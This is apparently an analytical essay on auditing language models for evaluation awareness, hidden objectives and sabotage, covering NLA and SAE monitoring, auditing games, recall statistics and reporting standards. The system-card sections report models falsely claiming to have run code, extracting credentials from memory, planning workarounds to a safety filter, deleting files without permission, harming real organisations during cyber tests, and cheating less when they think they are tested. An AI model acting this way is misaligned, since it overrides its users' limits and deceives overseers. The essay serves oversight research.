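The agreement with the NLA is partly circular. The researchers changed the activations at every layer, so the NLA was reading activations from which they had just removed the "test" direction. A fall in its readings shows that the NLA can read that direction, but the model might still recognise the test in some other way. The fall in spoken awareness is better evidence that the steering affected the model, and the realistic rewrites avoid the problem entirely.

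Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and steering to reduce its awareness of being tested leaves that rate unchanged. Either awareness was not suppressing misbehaviour, or the steering did not remove enough of it. If the rate instead rises to 5%, awareness may have been suppressing misbehaviour, or the steering may have impaired the model's judgement. Steering along random directions with equal side effects helps to separate these last two explanations, as it did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

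Abdelnabi and Salem found in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that the effect also varies between models, so a result from one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes the company's first large-scale use of SAEs to monitor training. Researchers listed concepts such as deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and evaluation awareness. An automated system found matching latents by comparing texts with and without each concept. The team regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a latent's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept.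 People reviewed the most concerning groups.

With such a threshold, each latent flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the reference set, even if nothing is wrong. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of how common a problem is, but the method is a sensible way to choose which transcripts to read. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never used the latents' activations directly as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid activating the latents without changing its behaviour.

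In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on while a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had to delete some files but lacked the right tool because of a bug, so it emptied them instead, and a latent for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral ones. That concern depends on the latent's label being accurate, and such labels are often only approximate.

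The team also studied why the model sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files a user had not asked it to delete. They cut real coding transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards negative emotions or a rigorous, systematic character made them less likely.

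Latents related to breaking rules made the destructive action more likely in some contexts and made the model more cautious in others, apparently by drawing attention to the violation. Suppressing these latents could therefore make some destructive actions more likely. These experiments used earlier versions of the model, in which Anthropic believes the problem was considerably worse than in the final version.

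### Reading transcripts that a monitor had already flagged

By September 2026, Anthropic had automated much of this reading. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a Claude-based investigator that read transcripts with an NLA to find places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

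In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that the second version won decisively "in my runs", though it had no way to run code. The NLA's descriptions at those tokens included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The NLA adds some evidence that the model represented it as false, which would make the claim more like a lie than an honest mistake.

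The second example is harder to interpret. Over many simulated months, the model supported a user who had become dependent on it, and kept directing them towards friends and a therapist. Nobody mentioned grading, but the NLA's descriptions included "a reward-model scoring example". The conversation was artificial, so the descriptions may reflect its style, and they don't show whether the model would have treated a real person differently.

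The report lists ten patterns. In one, the model seemed to have decided on a harmful action before it began reasoning about whether to take it. In another, it represented the user as having approved an action when the user had not. Anthropic concluded that none of the ten indicated a significant misalignment concern.

Anthropic's choice of transcripts limits this conclusion, because the investigator examined only those that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. This helps explain why a model did something suspicious, but it is a poor way to find a hidden aim that has not yet affected behaviour. If 100 transcripts involved such an aim and the monitor flagged 1% of transcripts that look harmless, only about one of the 100 would reach the investigator.

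The selection also prevents the assessor from estimating how common the patterns are in normal use. To do that, the assessor would have to run the same investigator on a random sample of transcripts. This would also show how often the investigator finds a discrepancy in ordinary transcripts, which matters because it was told to look for one.

Most of the transcripts, and all of the activations, came from an early snapshot of the model. Later training could have removed some of these patterns or introduced others. When a different version wrote the transcript, the activations show how the early snapshot processed the text, not what the other version represented while writing it. The findings are useful leads about the released model, but each needs checking on that model.

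### The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a broader measure from the November system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the internal readings contain no sign of evaluation awareness, 2 to 5 means weak signs or signs unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or higher means that the readings connect the awareness to a specific choice.

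| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

The share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test could be higher than 43%, because that figure excludes transcripts scored 2 to 5. It could also be lower if the tools invent references to testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the earlier system card, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered in roughly 29% of transcripts that it might be in a test. The two figures are not comparable, because the model only had to consider the possibility for a transcript to count towards the 29%.

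cheema finds the wording about prevalence confusing, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The second objection seems more serious. A judge that links awareness to a choice is interpreting the readings, and has not shown that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness. The score also leaves open whether the choice was better or worse.

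Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of audit transcripts. If awareness made no difference, the rate would also be 1% in equivalent real situations. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in all 43% of transcripts, the rate without it could be as high as 44%. The score alone cannot narrow this range. Running the same scenarios with awareness steered down, or with more realistic prompts, would give at least a rough estimate.

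An outside experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one environment over a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the result gives a reason to suspect that some tests make Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is.

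Anthropic had acknowledged the general problem earlier, in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR's outside review of part of that report relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

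### Related work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published little comparable to the white-box sections of Anthropic's system cards, but their work on how models behave in tests affects what those sections should measure.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, focusing on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas one would expect them to do better if models behave well to pass. The gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or incorrect purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially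 in opposite directions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, quoted in Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, reached a similar view about Gemini. Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. When it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge, it took more unethical actions. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was the solution to the puzzle.

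A single score for "the model thinks this is a test" combines cases that could affect behaviour in opposite ways. A model that thinks it is in an honesty test may become more honest, while one that thinks it is solving a puzzle may stop considering harm. NLAs could help because their descriptions can include what kind of test the model thinks it is in. An assessor could group transcripts by the type of test and compare behaviour between the groups, which would be more informative than a single percentage.

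### Investigating cybersecurity incidents

Internal evidence can also help explain past incidents. In one episode in the Mythos Preview system card, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had done this before, the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory.

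An SAE latent for security risks activated when the model first inspected the running program, and more strongly during the memory search. Text descriptions of the activations included "a secret exfiltration mechanism" and the word "risky". Other active latents related to persisting after failure and trying a fallback method. Anthropic suggests that the model's drive to complete the task outweighed its sense of the risk. Neither method gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong.

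In a second episode, the two methods seemed to give conflicting results. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Latents for secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the plan. But the text descriptions from when the filter first blocked the model described the workaround as legitimate, with the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call".

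Anthropic interprets the latents as tracking the fact that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. That is plausible, but the text descriptions could also have been mistaken. An assessor using only the latents might have reported deliberate concealment, while one using only the descriptions might have reported an honest misunderstanding. The filter caught the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

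Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case involving the later Mythos 5. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

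An alignment assessment depends heavily on whether the model represented its targets as part of the simulation. If so, it misjudged its surroundings; if it represented them as real, it was willing to harm outsiders to complete a task. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, made before the incident, reported internal evidence that the model represented its occasional reckless actions as transgressive while taking them.

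An NLA description such as "security exercise" would not show that the model still believed the task was an exercise. The prompt presented it as one, so the theme could appear in the activations either way. A better test would be to insert clear evidence that a target is real into the transcript just before the harmful step, then check whether both the descriptions and the model's next action change. If the descriptions change but the model continues anyway, a mistaken belief is unlikely to explain what it did.

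Anthropic has since added a behavioural measure of how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation is not real. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5. But Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

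## Estimating what an inspection has missed

Nobody can count what an inspection missed in a real model, because nobody has a full list of the model's features. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which they train a known behaviour into a model and ask auditors who have not been told about it to search the model. The share of planted behaviours that the auditors find estimates their recall, but only roughly when there are few games. If auditors find three behaviours out of three, their true recall could be as low as 37%, because auditors with that recall would find all three about 5% of the time.

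### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). These included putting chocolate in recipes and not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

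Three of the four teams found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu cite this in favour of interpretability, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. But that comparison confounds the value of the tools with the value of the data, and four teams are too few to separate the two.

Later work replaced the teams with AI agents, which can play the game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Agents found the hidden objective when they had a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a way to search the training data.

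Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that advantage when they tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. They trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text only. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of conversation, SAE, NLA and training-data search. The agent succeeded only if it established that the model knew its odd preferences were documented flaws of reward models, so finding an example of the behavior, such as chocolate in a recipe, was not enough.

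Agents with an NLA sometimes won without seeing any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. The website Noqta (2026) reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with an NLA and under 3% for the baselines. If those figures are right, the NLA helped a great deal, but agents using it still failed about six times out of seven.

The NLA began as a copy of the model under study, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. That seems fair, since an assessor could also build an NLA from a copy of a real model. The grading is more debatable. The researchers found that an earlier rubric gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, and the clause they added to correct this may have favoured the NLA. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd preferences that agents found. When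 agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, a plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

### AuditBench

A test with one hidden objective gives little evidence about recall for others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. It planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This gave 56 models.

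The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to conversation | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
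| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words are already written | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

A helper model wrote the prompts for the three most successful tools. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques gave no improvement over conversation alone.

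Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. Overall, behavioural tools clearly did better than internal ones.

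Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. With conversation alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. In one model sceptical of AI regulation, an SAE raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, though two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15. No internal tool helped to find the behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Asking the model to write user messages did help, because it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic.

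These rates depend on the investigator as well as its tools. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found latents related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator. A stronger investigator might use the same evidence better. Every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator always made ten guesses, so the benchmark cannot show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model.

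### An audit for overt sabotage

Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three harmful and two harmless versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). It trained the harmful versions to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. The harmless versions had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to judge all five.

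He classified every model correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's own report and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries, many of which described unrelated bad behaviour. An assessor who measured recall only on single transcripts would have concluded that the agent worked well.

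The audit relied on the models' behaviour, including their written reasoning, so it does not show whether internal tools would have done better. The test was easy in one respect, because a model with a real aim of this kind might hide it. It was fairly hard in another, because two of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of their responses on one set of ordinary coding tasks.

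### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

All these success rates come from planted behaviours, and a behaviour that arises in normal training may be harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. It compared seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, before and after training on a narrow topic, and found that the difference in activations over the first few tokens of a text revealed the topic. Mixing in unrelated training data greatly weakened these traces, but sometimes the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

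Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. It examined them with the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a model into next-token predictions. The lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Crude training may therefore damage a model in ways that hide the planted behaviour.

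Wang and colleagues' second experiment, on 163 models with planted medical biases, gave mixed results. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more medical skill, while models with a gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of their conversational ability. The researchers stress that these are only correlations.

There is less evidence on natural behaviours. Anthropic reports that one of its agents found the "spiritual bliss" state, an unplanted tendency of Claude models to drift into spiritual themes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that there was more. Neither case gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural behaviours there were to find.

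The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake might also estimate how many behaviours an audit has missed. If two teams audit a model separately and find a and b behaviours, with c found by both, the estimated total is ab/c. For example, if the teams find 12 and 10 behaviours, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. They have found 16 different behaviours, so about 4 remain. This assumes that the behaviours one team finds are no easier than average for the other to find, which is unlikely because both teams will tend to find the obvious ones. The true number missed is therefore probably higher. None of the audits described here used this method.

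Auditors of a real model also do not know what they are looking for, which rules out many detectors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that most existing methods require auditors to know the behaviour in advance, and often to have labelled examples of it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a few of the model's parameters on a small fixed dataset, which exposes planted behaviours even when auditors do not know what triggers them. Nobody has yet compared this method with other audit methods.

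### Measuring recall for each kind of feature

Average recall is of little use if the method finds simple, common features but misses complex, rare ones. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of complexity. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts. An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one internal tool, and had to predict the rest.

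The table gives the share of correct predictions for models that had not learned to explain their decisions. The gradient-based tool estimates how much each fact influences the decision.

| Facts in the rule | Examples only | With gradient-based tool | With SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 58.0% |

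Always giving the more common answer would score between 50% and 60%, so the agent had learned very little about the most complex rules. Part of this decline occurs because ten examples leave more possibilities open when a rule is complex, whichever tool the agent uses. The gradient-based tool became more useful for identifying which facts mattered as the rules grew more complex. Its lead over examples alone, on a score that combines recall and precision, grew from 6 points for the simplest rules to 23 for the most complex. SAE signals did no better than chance at telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

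Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their rules truthfully. Reading these models' explanations gave 81.8% accuracy, slightly higher than the 79.4% from the best internal tool. Anyone who plants a behaviour to test internal tools should therefore first check whether asking the model reveals it.

Pando did not vary how rare a feature was or when the model learned it. The design proposed here would cover both. Developers would plant one harmless behaviour, such as recommending an invented brand, and vary its trigger in three ways.

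| Property | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples with the trigger | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Trigger | One word | Two conditions together | An odd number of three conditions |
| When training includes it | First third | Middle third | Last third |

This gives 27 combinations. Ten models for each would make 270, fewer than Zhong and colleagues trained. Every model should show the behaviour equally reliably when the trigger is present, say at least 95% of the time. Otherwise, low recall might only mean that the model had barely learned the behaviour. Models with rare triggers may need longer training to reach that level, so the developers should also report how many examples each model saw.

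Wang and colleagues' results suggest ways to make models with planted behaviours more realistic. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers preserved more of the original model's abilities than training on example answers alone. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones helped further. In one model, the planted behaviour survived with 20% original weights but became too weak at 40%. Mixing general chat data into the training set, a common remedy for readable traces, made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, so developers should check its effect before relying on it.

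The auditors should also receive some models with nothing planted, without being told how many. Their recall should be measured on inputs that contain the trigger, to test whether the method can detect the feature at all, and again on inputs they choose themselves. The second measurement also counts features they miss because they never activate them, which may be the larger problem when the trigger is rare.

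Ten models per combination would give only a rough estimate of recall, because finding 5 of 10 is compatible with a recall from 19% to 81%. Using all 90 models at each level of rarity would narrow that range to about 39% to 61%. An assessor could then use the recall for the kind of feature in question.

### What finding nothing shows

Once an assessor knows the recall, a search that finds nothing gives an upper limit on how common a behaviour is. Let p be the share of transcripts in which the behaviour occurs and r the chance that the method detects it when it does. Each transcript then produces a detection with probability pr, so the chance of no detections in n independent transcripts is

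(1 − pr)ⁿ ≈ e^(−npr)

This falls to 5% when npr is about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

p ≤ 3 / (n × r)

With 10,000 transcripts and 90% recall, the upper limit on the rate is 0.033%. With 30% recall, it rises to 0.1%, and the assessor would need 30,000 transcripts to bring it back to 0.033%. Even a rate of 0.033% would mean about 330 cases in every million conversations.

The formula assumes that the transcripts are independent. In the sabotage audit, about 2,100 transcripts came from about 700 starting instructions. If transcripts that share an instruction always turned out alike, there would effectively be about 700 observations, and the limit at 90% recall would rise from 0.16% to 0.48%. The correct limit is probably between these two figures, and the assessor can estimate it from how similar the results are among transcripts that share an instruction.

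The transcripts also need to resemble real use. A backdoor will not show up in any number of transcripts if none contains its trigger. Provocative tests often make bad behaviour more common than in real use, so the limit would err on the high side, but they may leave out the situation that produces the behaviour. The formula also fails if a model hides the behaviour whenever it recognises a test. Internal evidence could then help only if the feature behind the behaviour stays active while the model hides it and the assessor has measured recall under those conditions.

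Recall is also an estimate. If a method detected 9 of 10 planted cases, its true recall could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. Using 61% in place of 90% raises the limit for 10,000 transcripts to 0.05%. The combined confidence is then at least 90%, because each of the two estimates has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Recall must also be measured for the whole procedure, including the step where a person dismisses apparent false alarms. If the method flags every real case but the reviewer wrongly dismisses half of them, the procedure's recall is 50%.

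The most serious problem is that a method may be unable to detect a particular feature at all. An SAE without a latent for the feature will miss it in the ten-thousandth transcript just as it did in the first. If b is the probability of such blindness, the chance of finding nothing is

b + (1 − b)(1 − pr)ⁿ

which never falls below b. With a 10% chance that the method is blind to the feature, no number of clean transcripts can support a limit at 95% confidence. With a 2% chance, the limit still exists and rises only slightly, to about 3.5 / (n × r).

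For this reason, success rates from auditing games do not belong in the formula. They measure how often a whole audit finds a behaviour, whereas r is the chance of detecting it in one transcript where it occurs. An audit-level rate is instead useful for updating the estimated probability that a model has a hidden behaviour at all. If that probability starts at 10%, a clean audit would lower it to about 4.5% at the best overall rate in AuditBench (58%), but only to about 8% at the average rate for its hardest group of models (22%).

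### Null controls

An audit also needs comparisons that show what its result would look like if there were nothing to find. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, is a good example. Developers sometimes edit these models to stop them from producing certain content, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. The study tested whether changing the activations could bring the content back.

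The researchers first ran the original model on matched prompts, such as a cat and a dog on the same pavement. Using an SAE, they identified 30 latents that responded to the cat, but more weakly after the edit. They then added the original model's values for those latents to the edited model's activations and used an image classifier to check whether cats reappeared in new scenes. They applied this to 67 combinations of concept and editing method, having excluded another 11, mostly because the edit had not reliably removed the concept.

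With one method of choosing layers, the concept reappeared in an average of 40% of images after the intervention. The rate was 0% without any intervention, 2% with equally strong changes to random latents, and 4% with latents for a different concept. In a separate comparison using another method of choosing layers, the rate was 22% with latents whose response the edit had weakened and 4% with latents whose response had survived. These controls make it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have produced the same images.

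These results do not show that the edited model had kept the concept, because the added values came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. Some successes were also only partial, such as cat fur without a cat, and the researchers had reused their test scenes while developing the method. For one editing method, the classifier originally found a cat in 76% of images. When the researchers fixed all the settings before generating new images, it found one in only 7 of 48 (15%), though still in none of the 48 controls.

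The SAE-based change rarely restored artistic styles. Adding the average difference between activations for matched prompts, without an SAE, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, so the SAE-based failures were not good evidence that the edits had removed styles more thoroughly. Shi and colleagues therefore limit each negative result to the direction and strength they tested. An assessor who finds nothing should do the same, and should also run the procedure on a model known to have a feature of the same kind. If the procedure fails there too, the original negative result is uninformative.

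## Reporting the evidence and deciding how much weight it carries

The people who act on an assessment, such as regulators or a developer's board, usually cannot rerun the analysis, so they depend on a written report. That report can be convincing even when its evidence from the model's internals is irrelevant. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this by giving an AI auditor evidence about the wrong case.

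The auditor, a small Qwen model, wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, citing the evidence it received. Yoo gave it ten versions of the evidence for each passage, which produced 600 reports. One version contained notes on the passage itself. Another contained readings from inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, such as labelled SAE latents. A control version contained readings in the same format for a different passage.

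The auditor made 10.1 citations per report when the internal readings matched the passage and 9.7 when they came from the wrong passage. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Of the 60 reports based on the wrong readings, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. So many of the auditor's conclusions were right because it could still read the passage. Someone looking for a model's hidden aims has no such text to read, so citing weak evidence without a warning would do more damage.

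Adding internal readings to the passage notes raised the reports' usefulness slightly, from 4.68 to 4.92. But the combined package contained seven times as much evidence as the notes alone, and misuse rose in all 60 cases. A developer that uses a model to write up its findings could run the same control by giving the model readings from an unrelated transcript. If the conclusion stays the same, the original readings were not supporting it.

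### What a report has to contain

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers first name the model, the layers and the behaviour, and set clear criteria for success. The next steps are to choose baselines, such as random directions, and to run the method with different seeds and settings. The report should identify the exact snapshot that produced the activations, because developers can change a model's weights and keep its product name. It should also state whether the same snapshot generated the transcripts.

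How the assessor selected the transcripts can matter more than their number. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. A report giving only the 141,000 figure would have been accurate, but readers could not have noticed the gap.

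Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence of high recall, because it is compatible with a true recall of 47% and the staff already knew what those incidents looked like.

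A report should also list the methods the assessor tried and dropped. If 20 useless probes each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The report should be equally open about scores. cheema objects that Anthropic did not fully disclose the results behind its 43% figure for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2. Publishing the share of transcripts at each score from 1 to 10 would have helped.

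Even careful studies can be hard to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Even a small choice, such as measuring probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them in activation patching, can change which components seem important.

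Lan and colleagues propose tracing each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, so that readers can see which claims fail if an experiment or assumption is wrong. They also want a public platform for replications and negative results that never become papers. Their suggested guidelines include running each method on a null baseline and checking the recall of individual SAE latents. They warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

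### Five dimensions for grading a finding

Barez and colleagues propose grading interpretability findings on five dimensions and reporting all of them, including the unfavourable ones.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the components ranked as important matter when researchers change them? | Agreement between predicted and measured effects |
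| Completeness | How much do the identified components account for? | Share of variance left unexplained |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings or wording? | (Highest score − lowest score) / average score |
| Causal validity | Do the components cause this behaviour and not others? | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | Accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it |

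A single best score is not enough because it doesn't show how much a probe's result depends on the layer. If a probe has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 at three layers, the stability measure is 0.25/0.85, or 0.29.

For causal validity, let M be the model's normal score on a behaviour. M₋ is its score with the identified components ablated, and M₊ is its score with all the other components ablated. Then

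necessity = 1 − M₋ / M  and  sufficiency = M₊ / M

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests. It refuses 27% with a group of components ablated and 36% with only that group active. The group's necessity is 0.7 and its sufficiency is 0.4, so refusal depends heavily on the group but also needs other components.

Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the ablation lowers refusals by 63 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary chemistry questions by 7, specificity is 63/(63 + 7), or 0.9. Adding nine more control tasks that each change by 7 points lowers it to 63/(63 + 70), or 0.47, although the model and the ablation are the same. A specificity score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of controls.

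Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the only reasonable ones, that pass marks can be arbitrary, and that grading all five dimensions takes substantial resources. The measures have a larger gap when they are used to support a claim that a feature is absent, because a method can score well on completeness and still miss a weakly represented feature. A report making such a claim therefore also needs recall estimates for weakly represented features.

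### What access outside evaluators need and have

An outsider can check such a report only with access to the model, information about it and enough time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three access levels, which they believe correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

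| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs | Minimal | Best practice |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as activations or token probabilities | Substantial | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full internals, including gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative |

An evaluator can run a ready-made probe at AL2, but generally needs AL3 to plant behaviours and measure recall. Outside evaluators often get only AL1 and little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving more access, since token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage such risks, partly by offering tools through a controlled interface instead of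 sharing the weights.

Access at Anthropic has since widened. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. It also set conditions for evaluators, such as having expertise and holding no equity in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

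Those redactions can be extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of it could plausibly be read in several ways.

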